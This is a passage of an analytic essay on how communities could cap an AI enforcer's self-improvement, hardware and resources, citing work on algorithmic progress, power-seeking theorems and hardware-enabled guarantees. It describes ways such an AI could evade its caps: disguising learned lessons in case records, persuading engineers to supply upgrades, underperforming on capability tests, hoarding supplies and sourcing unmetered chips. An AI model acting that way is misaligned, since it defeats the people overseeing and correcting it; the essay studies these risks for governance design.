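Extra copies help most with work that divides easily. Twice as many copies can watch twice as much border, but research is harder to divide. *AI software progress*, a page of summaries from Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, describes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

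Learning during use is hard to ban because a good enforcer has to remember facts such as Upstream's patrols tending to stray over the border in fog. Inspectors could restore the enforcer to its tested version every month and let it keep only a public record of past cases. But over the years, the enforcer could fill that record with lessons on how to work faster, disguised as facts about the cases.

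Training a successor normally takes a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide. But a small model can learn from a large one's answers using much less computing power, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT but took only 3 percent of the computing power to train. Inspectors who looked only for training runs as large as the enforcer's own would miss a distilled successor.

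Persuasion is the hardest route to measure, because the enforcer has to talk to people to do its job. It might mention to an engineer in Downstream that a certain change would make patrol software faster. Downstream could then develop the change for its own reasons and later offer it to the enforcer as a routine update, with no payment or signed agreement.

Because the safeguards on every route to self-improvement have gaps, inspectors should also test how capable the enforcer is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing AI models on one scale of ability, even if they took different tests, and detecting sudden accelerations in ability. But an enforcer could do badly on purpose, so a rising score is better evidence of a breach than a flat score is of compliance.

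### Why fixed hardware leaks

A cap on hardware is the simplest to inspect. Suppose the communities permanently limit the enforcer to 1,000 chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the enforcer gets the new algorithms, its chips can do the work of 3,000 after one year, 9,000 after two and 27,000 after three.

A threefold gain a year is realistic for running AI models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) got this figure from how much the cost of running openly available models had fallen, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. For training models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This equals a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*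 lists both figures alongside a guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives somewhat higher estimates that are broadly consistent with earlier ones.

Other recent estimates are much higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of ten times a year for training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the training needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Its estimate of 60× is an average over several levels of ability, weighted by the author's judgement.

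| Efficiency gain per year | What 1,000 chips are worth after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3,400 chips |
| 2 times | 8,000 |
| 3 times | 27,000 |
| 10 times | 1 million |
| 50 times | 125 million |
| 60 times | 216 million |

The estimates differ widely because the data are poor. Companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, and tests of ability become too easy before anyone can use them to track a long-term trend. Ho reports published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. He concedes that one of his papers may have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time.

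The row for 1.5 times comes from work that makes hardware caps look more effective. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Even after adding gains reported by other researchers, they could explain an improvement of less than 100 times at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

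Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The biggest was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth of the computing power of the design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from companies buying more hardware, so a small fixed allowance of chips would also reduce what the enforcer gains from new algorithms.

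That is encouraging, but their experiments used small models, and they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of modern ones. Ho points out that in the year before he wrote, AI improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better training data explain this more easily. An enforcer that watches every border would collect plenty of data.

Even a gain at the low end of the table matters. In the earlier example with 20 equal communities, half the communities could overrule an enforcer with a strength of 3.2 until its strength roughly doubled. Software that did 27 times as much work might double the enforcer's strength through much better planning, though it wouldn't make the enforcer 27 times as strong because it wouldn't add any robots or weapons.

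The communities could compensate by removing two thirds of the chips each year, which would leave 37 after three years. If new algorithms actually made each chip only 1.5 times as productive each year, those 37 would do the work of 125 of the original chips, and the enforcer might be too weak to stop a raid. If the gain were ten times a year, they would do the work of 37,000. A better solution is to control the software as well. New algorithms make the chips more productive only if somebody installs them, so a hardware cap is much more effective if the enforcer has to keep running the program that people tested.

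### What a fixed system makes easier

People can learn a lot about a program that doesn't change. Suppose the enforcer correctly handles all 3,000 simulated disputes in a test. If the disputes are independent and resemble real ones, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it will fail in fewer than one real dispute in a thousand. Each later year of good behaviour adds to the evidence. After a redesign, the testers have to start again. If the enforcer redesigned itself every month and the tests took two months, they would never finish testing any version before it was replaced.

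A fixed design also avoids the risk that the enforcer's goals will change over a long series of redesigns. If each redesign has a 99 percent chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they survive a hundred redesigns is only 37 percent. *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin's paper about limited AI guardians, cites a similar argument by Alex Mennen that an AI which doesn't go through runaway self-improvement is easier to align with human goals, partly because people can monitor its goals more easily.

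These advantages don't answer an objection that jimrandomh raised in 2011 under Althaus's post. He argued that a capped AI in full control of the world is still nearly as hard to make safe as an uncapped one. He noted that some of its plans might be too complex for people to understand. He also thought most people might come to trust the AI so much that they wouldn't object to anything it did, which would make Goertzel's rule against unpopular actions useless.

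The objection is weaker against an enforcer that the communities can overrule, and the cap on self-improvement helps them stay able to overrule it. But his point about trust applies to limited enforcers too. After fifty peaceful years, communities may stop paying for inspectors and stop practising how to act together.

A fixed program doesn't prevent goal drift either. Suppose the enforcer learned to recognise armed machines when household robots could barely lift a chair. Forty years later, an ordinary gardening robot can cut through steel, and the enforcer treats a family moving house with three of them as an invasion. The same program passed 3,000 tests, but those tests were based on the weaker robots of the time. Testers therefore have to keep writing new tests even if the enforcer stays the same.

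### Telling repair from improvement

When the new tests find a fault, somebody has to be able to fix it. An enforcer that can't be changed keeps its original flaws and becomes easier to capture, because the communities' hackers improve while its defences do not. So the cap must allow repairs, and inspectors need a way to tell a repair from an improvement.

Inspectors could score the enforcer on a range of skills at launch and set each score to 100. If new hull designs later made it worse at telling fishing boats from landing craft, and that score fell to 70, a repair would be allowed to restore it to about 100 but would have to leave the other scores roughly unchanged. Inspectors should always compare the new scores with those at launch. If they compared each version only with the one before and allowed a rise of 1 percent each time, a hundred repairs could raise a score from 100 to about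 270.

This rule doesn't cover flaws that were there from the beginning. If the enforcer could never detect a poisoned river, teaching it to do so would give it a new ability. The communities might still want that, but they should decide on it openly as a change to the cap. If an engineer can call any new ability a repair, they can remove the cap one update at a time.

Correcting the enforcer's goals can also improve its abilities. Telling it that gardening robots aren't weapons changes what it tries to stop and doesn't obviously make it more capable, but an enforcer that better understands what counts as a weapon will also understand weapons better. Testing all its skills after every correction would catch only large side effects.

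The enforcer could report its own faults, but it shouldn't write or install the repairs. Outsiders could do this work, and they should keep the previous version in case they need to restore it. They would be an obvious target for capture. In his comment, jimrandomh suggested that corrections might be safe if they came only from a trustworthy group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided they kept their sanity and values as they grew extremely old. A group with members from many communities, serving short terms, would be easier to arrange. Each repair could also require separate approval from several members, so that bribing one of them wouldn't be enough to get a repair approved.

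### Turchin's narrow guardian

A designer could avoid many of these problems by building a guardian that has no general intelligence to improve. Turchin thinks people need a powerful AI to stop others from building a dangerous one, but that a powerful general AI would itself be dangerous. He proposes narrow AI instead, which does one kind of task very well and gets its power from large amounts of data and other resources. His early example is the electromechanical machine that Alan Turing built to help break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It gave the Allies an enormous advantage, but it could only test possible settings of the cipher machine.

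Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe four levels of guardian:

- a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI
- a system built by a large international project that relies on extensive knowledge and models of the world
- a network of narrow AIs acting as police
- Goertzel's highly intelligent Nanny

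They suggest that a second-level guardian could be made of many opaque neural networks, which would prevent it from redesigning itself, and could be too large to escape onto the internet. They also hope for a path between a guardian too weak to control dangerous research and one too strong for people to control. This is very close to the aim of a limited enforcer.

Neither of those safeguards seems reliable. A program can train a new neural network on an existing one's answers without understanding how the original works, and this process, called distillation, also makes the model smaller. Opacity does hinder the people who have to inspect and repair the guardian. A system that relies on data also grows more capable as it collects more, even if its program stays the same.

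Narrow AI can also be powerful. Most of Turchin's paper is about how a country could use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, for example by finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Besides codebreaking, he lists drone swarms, planning software and AI that designs weapons. An AI that can't improve itself could still defeat everyone if it were good enough at one of these.

In Turchin's plan, a country would use such an advantage to take over the world, set up "AI Police" to watch every laboratory that might build a dangerous AI, and then ban advanced AI research or advance it slowly along some safe path. He says he is not recommending this and that "there is nothing good about such a plan", because it means starting a war with everyone else. The advantage might last no more than a year, and a country that overestimated it could cause a world war. Corrupt officials might use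 the system for themselves. He would prefer countries to form a UN committee to prevent global risks, though he thinks it would also need AI police.

His machinery may be more useful than his plan. An enforcer between communities could use narrow systems to watch borders and disable vehicles, and leave hard questions of interpretation to human judges. A radar program can't redesign itself or talk anyone into helping it. But such an enforcer would be slower and would probably struggle with attacks unlike any in its data. It would also depend more on its human staff, who can be bribed or threatened.

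### Whether the enforcer would want to break the cap

If the enforcer has general intelligence, it may have a reason to improve itself even if its goals are exactly what people intended. A smarter enforcer would stop more raids, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Limiting the goal doesn't obviously help. Nick Bostrom has argued that even an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep gathering resources to check its count, since it could never be completely sure. An enforcer might do the same because it could never be completely sure that no community was planning a raid.

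Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turns this argument into an economic model. People differ in strength, s, from 0 to 1, and those with strength s hold resources f(s). An AI can spend c(y) to acquire a strength of y, and can then take everything from anyone weaker. It is left with

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI keeps growing as long as the next bit of strength gains more resources, f(y), than it uses up, c′(y). Suppose resources are spread evenly and add up to 1. If reaching a strength of y uses up 0.4y², every increase gains more than it uses, so the AI takes everything and has 0.6 left. If it uses up y², the AI does best by stopping at a strength of 0.5, with 0.25 left. This holds whatever the AI would use the resources for, as long as it can use more of them.

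In the model, the weaker people cannot form alliances. But communities could join forces against a limited enforcer, so it might lose everything if it grew openly. It would then do better to stay small, or to grow in secret until no alliance could stop it.

Joshua Gans's main result is that a paperclip AI would never switch on an AI specialised in gaining power if it foresaw the consequences. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it would need such a specialist to gain power. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and have different goals, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources for itself. People face the same problem with the paperclip AI.

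The paperclip AI might try to write a better contract that requires the specialist to hand over whatever it gains and then shut down. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished, so it would have a reason to keep running and accumulating power as long as more might be needed.

The result depends on the assumption that self-improvement means creating a separate AI. Gans says the problem comes back if an AI can redesign itself and still keep its original goals, and he leaves open whether it can. Several of the six routes don't obviously require a separate AI. An enforcer that keeps better notes or writes itself a useful tool doesn't have to worry that a rival will take its resources. An enforcer would also lose its reason to hold back if someone found a way to make a successor reliably share its maker's goals, so progress on that safety problem could make this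 one worse.

Even if the assumption holds, the paperclip AI still switches on AIs that specialise in research, because in the model they have no power of their own and can't take anything from it. An enforcer could, for the same reason, switch on research AIs to find more efficient algorithms. Gans's argument therefore gives little protection against an enforcer becoming more capable without exceeding its hardware cap.

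### Binding the systems it helps to build

Research is also where AI already helps build better AI. Most figures on AI's share of this work come from the laboratories themselves, which decide what to count and have reasons to impress investors. Epoch AI published a narrower measurement in July 2026, based on contributions to OpenAI's Codex codebase. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. Epoch AI treats this rise as a sign that AI is helping, but it is weak evidence about research, because writing more code is not the same as discovering better algorithms.

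How much an enforcer could gain from AI research depends on the returns to research effort. In the models that economists and AI researchers use, each round of improvement produces a bigger one if a given percentage increase in research effort yields a larger percentage increase in software efficiency, and the improvements dwindle if it yields a smaller one. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. A shortage of hardware for large experiments might slow the process, so a hardware cap would still help, even though it can't be enforced perfectly. Given this uncertainty, designers would be sensible to treat AI research and the training of successors as the most dangerous routes to self-improvement, and to forbid the enforcer from doing either.

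A ban on building successors also has to cover indirect help. For the similar problem between countries, Patell and Guest suggest a guarantee that each system passes on by refusing to help create a successor that lacks it. They acknowledge that controlling how one AI behaves is already hard, and that controlling a whole line of them is presumably harder.

The problem is easier for an enforcer, because it doesn't have to develop AI at all. A ban on helping to build AI is much simpler than a rule that allows help only if the result is safe, because inspectors could look for any sign of such work without having to judge its safety or quality. The enforcer would still need to refuse communities' requests for this kind of help, including requests from friendly ones. If Upstream asked it to help improve a weather-forecasting AI and it agreed, Upstream could use the same methods to build a better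 planner for its army.

The communities will eventually want to replace the enforcer, and the people who build the replacement will probably use other AI systems, which the rule against building successors doesn't bind. If one of those systems wrote a replacement that was free to improve itself, the communities would lose the cap even though the old enforcer had obeyed it. The guarantee would have to cover every AI that helped with the work, or people would have to check the replacement as thoroughly as they would a first enforcer.

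Patell and Guest warn that a guarantee that passes itself on forever would probably mean suppressing people's ability to change an AI's goals, which many researchers consider essential for avoiding accidents. It could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles as firmly as good ones. A limited enforcer is worth having mainly because people can correct it, so a cap that nobody could remove would defeat part of its purpose. The communities need to be able to change the cap together, but neither the enforcer nor any single community should be able to change it alone.

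## Limiting what the enforcer may own and use

An enforcer can become stronger without becoming more intelligent if it acquires more machines. A resource cap is meant to prevent this. Like a budget, it has to specify which resources count, whether the limit applies to what the enforcer holds or what it receives each year, who supplies the enforcer, and what happens to anything it doesn't use.

The cap has to cover computing power, energy, materials, money and weapons together, because the enforcer could trade one for another. An enforcer with a strict limit on chips but none on money could rent computing time from Downstream. So the cap has to cover everything the enforcer uses, including loans, gifts and services, as well as what it owns. Money is the hardest to count because it is easy to hide, and it can buy everything else. Designers might forbid the enforcer to hold any and have the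 communities supply its electricity and spare parts directly.

A yearly limit suits energy, which the enforcer uses up. Robots, weapons and chips last for years and accumulate, so they need a limit on the total the enforcer holds. If the enforcer receives 100 patrol robots a year and each works for ten years, it will end up with 1,000. If better maintenance makes them last twenty years, it will end up with 2,000 under the same yearly limit.

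### Saving the allowance

Suppose the communities give the enforcer 100 units of supplies a year and let it keep whatever is left over. If it does its job with 50 and stores the rest, it will have 500 units after ten years without ever exceeding its allowance. In the eleventh year it could use 600 units, twelve times its normal amount. Its strength probably wouldn't rise twelvefold, but in the earlier example with 20 equal communities, half of them could no longer overrule a well-chosen enforcer once its strength had roughly doubled.

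The simplest remedy is to make unused supplies expire. If they expire at the end of each year, the enforcer carries nothing over to the next. If they expire after two years, it can carry over at most one year's allowance (100 units), however long it waits.

Expiry can encourage an enforcer to spend money just to avoid losing it. US federal agencies lose much of their money if they haven't committed it by the end of the fiscal year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), found that agencies' spending on contracts in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. An enforcer could likewise spend expiring money on batteries and robots, which don't expire. So expiry works only alongside a limit on how much the enforcer may store in any form.

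The enforcer may need a reserve, because a war could use up several years' supplies in a month. The communities can keep that reserve themselves and release it when they agree there is an emergency. They may release it too late, but the enforcer can't use the reserve against them without first taking it by force.

### Why an enforcer would want more

An enforcer might save half its allowance without planning any harm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. Thinking and acting take matter, energy, space and time, and an AI with more of these can usually do more of whatever it is trying to do. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would try to get more computing power, unless its designers took care to prevent it.

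Omohundro's argument was informal, but Alexander Turner and several colleagues stated it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always follows the best possible plan. The paper defines the agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over a wide range of possible rewards.

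Suppose such an agent has to choose between two doors. Behind one is a single final outcome, and behind the other it can choose from three. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the best outcome is behind the second door, so the agent would choose that door for three quarters of these possible goals. The theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments. If one action leaves open copies of all the outcomes that another does, plus others, then the best plan keeps the larger set of options open for most ways of assigning the rewards. An agent usually has few options once it is shut down, and it usually has more options if it owns more resources.

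The theorems assume a finite world and an agent that plans perfectly, and the results about final outcomes also assume that the agent is very patient. Even under these assumptions, seeking power isn't always the best plan. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is less likely to be best than one that leads to a power of 2/3. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumptions of a finite world and perfect planning. It covers any decision-making process that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing its settings, such as its goal.

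Both papers count possible goals, but an enforcer's designers would try to give it a goal that leads it to respect the cap, not pick one at random. The theorems are more useful as a warning about what would probably happen if the designers failed.

When Goertzel proposed his AI Nanny, he called Omohundro's arguments "mainly evolutionary" and said they apply to an AI that competes for survival with others about as intelligent and powerful as itself. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody sneaked a rival AI past its defences or it met aliens. This reply seems to miss the main point, because extra computing power would help a chess robot even if it were alone in the world. Turner's basic model doesn't include rivals either. The reply also wouldn't apply to a limited enforcer. Designers would deliberately keep it close in strength to the strongest community, so it would normally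 have a rival of similar power, which Goertzel treated as an exception.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow made a more careful reply in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He did not find a separate bias towards acquiring resources, and he concluded that the biases he did find at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

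Gallow's reply still holds when the enforcer expects stronger rivals, because it doesn't depend on the agent being stronger than everyone else. But the reply is about randomly chosen desires, whereas the enforcer's goal includes being able to defeat the strongest community. Weapons and computing power help it do that, especially if it expects that community to outgrow it. An enforcer that wanted to leave less to chance would also have a reason to build up a reserve. A faithful enforcer could therefore want to exceed its cap as much as a treacherous one, so the communities need a way to enforce the cap that doesn't depend on the enforcer's motives.

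### Two-year money for the US Army

One old method is to fund a force for only a short period at a time. The US Constitution allows Congress to raise armies but forbids it to fund them for more than two years at a time. House members also serve two-year terms, so every new House has to decide whether the army should continue. In *Federalist* 26, Hamilton presented this as a safeguard against a permanent army that nobody had voted for recently. The Constitution sets no such limit for the navy, which was less able to occupy a town.

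In 1904 the US solicitor general advised that the limit applied to supporting soldiers but not to buying their guns and other equipment. Congress now usually gives the army three years to commit money for weapons. The limit is therefore weakest for equipment that lasts, the kind an enforcer would find most useful to accumulate.

In 1877 the US Army kept operating for months without funding from Congress. Democrats in the House wanted to keep the president from using troops to support Republican state governments in the South, and Congress adjourned in March without funding the army for the year that began in July. Soldiers received no pay until November, but they still fought a war against the Nez Perce people in the north-west and helped put down a national railway strike. In 1878 Congress used the army's next funding bill to pass the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricted the use of the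 army to enforce the law.

So Congress could steer the army by controlling its funding, even though cutting off the money didn't stop it. This was bad for black Southerners, many of whom had relied on federal troops to protect them from violence at elections. Communities that supply an enforcer could steer it in the same way. Without amending its list of powers, they might keep paying only on condition that it stops helping people who are locked inside Upstream.

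The soldiers of 1877 could carry on because they already had weapons and expected to be paid eventually. How quickly a cut-off works depends on what the supplier withholds. If the enforcer's robots last ten years and the communities stop delivering new ones, it loses about a tenth of them each year. If the communities cut off its electricity, it may stop within days, unless it has stored some. To control a captured enforcer quickly, the communities therefore have to be able to withhold something it uses up fast. But relying on such a supply also makes it easier for them to deprive a faithful enforcer of what it needs, as the American states deprived Congress of money under the Articles of Confederation by not paying their requisitions.

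### Chips that keep to a budget

The chips themselves could enforce a limit on the enforcer's computing power. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a simpler "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could count the chip's calculations and block any that broke the rules. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

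A total budget is easy to check by adding up the counts from all the chips. The communities might also want to limit how much computing goes into any one result, so that the enforcer could run many small border checks but not train a large new AI. This second limit is harder to check because chips pass work back and forth. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip keeps a single running total, the first may add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 reported by the second and get 5,000. The paper's solution is to attach a list of each chip's separate count to the data, so that the first chip does not count its own work twice and gets the correct total of 3,000.

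The communities also need a way to switch the chips off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each chip should work only while it has a valid licence, so the communities can stop it by letting the licence expire. This is more reliable than sending a stop signal, which the enforcer could keep from reaching the chips. If a licence lasts three months, however, a captured enforcer could keep running for up to three months after the communities refuse to renew it. Shorter licences reduce this delay, but they give the communities more work and more chances to disable the enforcer by mistake.

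The chips could require signatures from several communities before accepting a licence. With 20 communities, the number of signatures required determines how many communities it takes to keep the enforcer running, and how many can cut off its computing power by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed to renew | Communities that can switch it off by refusing | Communities that can keep it running |
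|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 16 | 5 | 16 |

If renewal requires signatures from 16 of the 20 communities, any five can switch off the enforcer by refusing to sign and then attack their neighbours. If it requires only six, a captured enforcer can keep its chips running with the support of six communities, even if the other 14 object. Requiring signatures from about half the communities avoids both extremes, though an alliance of ten could still disable the enforcer without fighting it.

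Petrie and colleagues also describe a baseline that nobody could withdraw, which would let a chip keep doing some basic work after its licence expired. For an enforcer, this might be enough computing power to watch the borders and call for help. But a captured enforcer would keep the same baseline. Petrie and Aarne add that designers couldn't reliably fix security flaws in the baseline once the chips were in use.

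The savings problem can recur with chip licences. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a licence allows a certain number of processor cycles instead of running until a fixed date, the operator could secretly leave the chip idle to save up usage time. An enforcer could do this with thousands of chips and then run them all at once. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, but each chip would need a clock that the enforcer couldn't slow down. Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring reports on how much the operator has used each chip.

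None of this is ready yet. Petrie and Aarne estimated that enclosures that reveal tampering could be available within one to three years, and a fuller system within two to four if it proved easy to add to existing hardware. Otherwise, chip makers would have to build it into new designs, which would take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as research and development.

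An eight-year wait would matter little for an enforcer in the far future, but the cases might not resist an owner as capable as the enforcer. According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken the devices now on sale that have the highest rating under a US government standard for physical security, but it is unclear how well they would resist state-backed attackers. An AI enforcer with its own workshops could be at least as dangerous as those attackers, and it would have years to practise.

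The enforcer could also look for chips without guarantee processors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips will stay in use long after new ones include such controls. Or the enforcer could have chips doctored at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking perhaps one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone had doctored 1,000 chips, the testers would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one, but with 100 doctored chips the chance would be only about 10 percent.

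A community might sabotage the chips too. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc of countries makes the guarantee processors for another, it could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips. If Upstream made the enforcer's processors, it could switch them off on the morning of its raid. Petrie and Aarne mention putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and letting any two outvote the third, so Upstream would need help from a second manufacturer.

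Finally, a guarantee processor limits only the chip beside it. It can't count robots or fuel, and it can't reliably detect whether a message from outside contains the result of a large calculation that somebody else did for the enforcer. Inspectors would still have to watch for that.

### Letting the communities hold the chips

The communities could also keep the enforcer's chips on their own land. Patell and Guest discuss this as a form of escrow, in which a third party holds valuable property that the owner loses if it breaks a promise. In their version, the United States would house many of its AI chips somewhere it had little control. It could still use them remotely, but the hosts might seize or destroy them if it broke its promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

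In ordinary escrow, the holder must eventually return the property, so the owner can behave well until then and misbehave afterwards. Having the owner use its chips remotely avoids this, because the hosts never have to give them back. Patell and Guest find it harder to say how much the owner should put at risk, since a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that has powerful AI. An enforcer's stake depends on how much of its strength it would lose with the chips.

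Suppose one community has a strength of 6, nineteen others each have a strength of 1, and a sure win again takes 1.5 times the opponent's strength. The enforcer then needs a strength of 9 to deter the strongest community, but ten of the smaller communities could overrule it only if its strength were at most about 6.7. No level of strength meets both requirements.

Suppose that each of the 20 communities hosts a twentieth of the enforcer's chips, that 60 percent of its strength depends on those chips, and that this part falls in proportion to the number destroyed. If the ten destroyed their chips, an enforcer with a strength of 9.5 would fall to 6.65, and they could barely defeat it. If the leader alone destroyed its chips, the enforcer would fall only to about 9.2, still enough to deter the leader. So hosting can create a permitted range where there was none, though in this case a very narrow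 one. This works only if the leader hosts no more than an equal share. If it hosted chips in proportion to its strength, it could destroy 24 percent of the enforcer's chips and reduce the enforcer's strength to about 8.1.

Relying on remote chips makes the enforcer easier to disrupt. Upstream could jam the enforcer's communications during a raid, so the patrol machines would need some chips of their own. The hosts could also try to capture the enforcer by tampering with the chips they hold. The sealed cases described by Petrie and colleagues would help, because they would prevent a host from reading or altering what a chip is doing while still allowing the host to smash it.

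Patell and Guest also worry that a strong enough owner could take its property back by force. They note that the hosts might be able to destroy the chips as soon as they saw the owner attack someone, so the owner would have to strike its victim and the hosts at the same time. With 20 hosts, that would be a much bigger operation than attacking one community.

Spreading the chips out helps less if the hosts react slowly. Suppose each raid has a 90 percent chance of recovering the chips before the host can destroy them, and the raids succeed independently. The enforcer would have only a 12 percent chance of recovering everything, but on average it would recover 90 percent of the chips. The hosts therefore need a way to destroy the chips within seconds, perhaps with charges that go off if anyone breaks in. Such charges carry the same risk of false alarms, accidental or staged, as machines that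 shut themselves down.

Even instant destruction of its chips would have little effect on an enforcer that had spares elsewhere. If it had been permitted to save half its allowance for ten years, it could keep operating after the hosts destroyed everything they held.

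## How a growing community overtakes a capped enforcer

The limits described so far restrict the enforcer but leave the communities free to grow. An enforcer that respects its caps stays the same while the farms, factories and laboratories around it improve, so one community may eventually become too strong for it to punish, even without breaking any rules.

A simple formula gives the time this takes. Let R be the enforcer's initial strength divided by that of the strongest community, and let a be the lead it needs to count on winning. If the community's strength grows at a continuous rate g and the enforcer's at a rate h, the community overtakes it after

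t = ln(R/a) / (g − h)

years. Overtaking here means that the enforcer can no longer count on winning, which happens some time before the community is the stronger of the two.

With a tenfold lead, an a of 1.5 and a frozen enforcer (h = 0), the community overtakes the enforcer in 38 years if it grows at 5 percent a year, but in only 2.7 years if it doubles every year. A tenfold lead is also a generous assumption. In the earlier example with 20 equal communities, it would make the enforcer too strong for half of them to overrule, and a well-chosen enforcer was only 3.2 times as strong as any one of them.

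| Growth of the strongest community | Time with a tenfold lead | Time with a lead of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 95 years | 38 years |
| 5 percent a year | 38 years | 15 years |
| 20 percent a year | 9.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Doubling every month | 2.7 months | 1.1 months |

A bigger initial lead gives the enforcer little extra time, because doubling the lead adds only the time the community takes to double. Letting the enforcer grow doesn't help much either if it grows more slowly than the community. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which introduces a scenario about slowing AI development, gives the example of one country growing at 150 percent a year and another at 100 percent. After ten years the first is nine times as big as the second. At these rates, an enforcer that started with a tenfold lead over the faster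 country and doubled every year would lose its safe margin in eight and a half years.

The enforcer also needs time to notice the growth and respond. If the community doubles every year, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 during a six-month delay, so the enforcer has to start acting while its lead is still 2.1. A lead that starts at 3.2 falls to 2.1 in seven months. At 5 percent growth, the same delay hardly matters. If the community doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 64 during the delay, and the enforcer would need a lead of 96 to act in time.

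### Growth that speeds up

The formula assumes steady percentage growth, but growth may accelerate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, and calls its own conclusions tentative.

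It illustrates the idea with the curve Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output and kY₀ its initial growth rate. A community whose strength follows this curve, starting at 5 percent growth, overtakes a frozen enforcer with a tenfold lead after 17 years, compared with 38 under steady 5 percent growth. A hundredfold lead would last 84 years under steady growth but less than 20 on this curve, which goes to infinity in year 20. Real growth would hit some limit first, though Forethought thinks infrastructure could double within weeks with the best possible technology.

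A lead also widens under this kind of growth. If Upstream starts twice the size of Downstream and both follow the same law, with initial growth rates of 10 and 5 percent a year, Upstream will be three times as big after five years and six times as big after eight.

Trade makes such an escape harder. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like one large economy, so a single country can outgrow them only if it starts with more than half of world output. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share from its present one of about a quarter, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Growing without trade would still be expensive at first, because no country makes everything it needs. The leading country might accept the loss if it expected fast growth to make up for it soon.

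A community could escape its enforcer long before it reaches the 50 percent threshold. In the earlier model, no permitted strength remains for the enforcer once the strongest community holds about 22 percent of the total. An eightfold rise in its share would take one of 20 equal communities from 5 to 40 percent, which is well above that limit but still below 50 percent.

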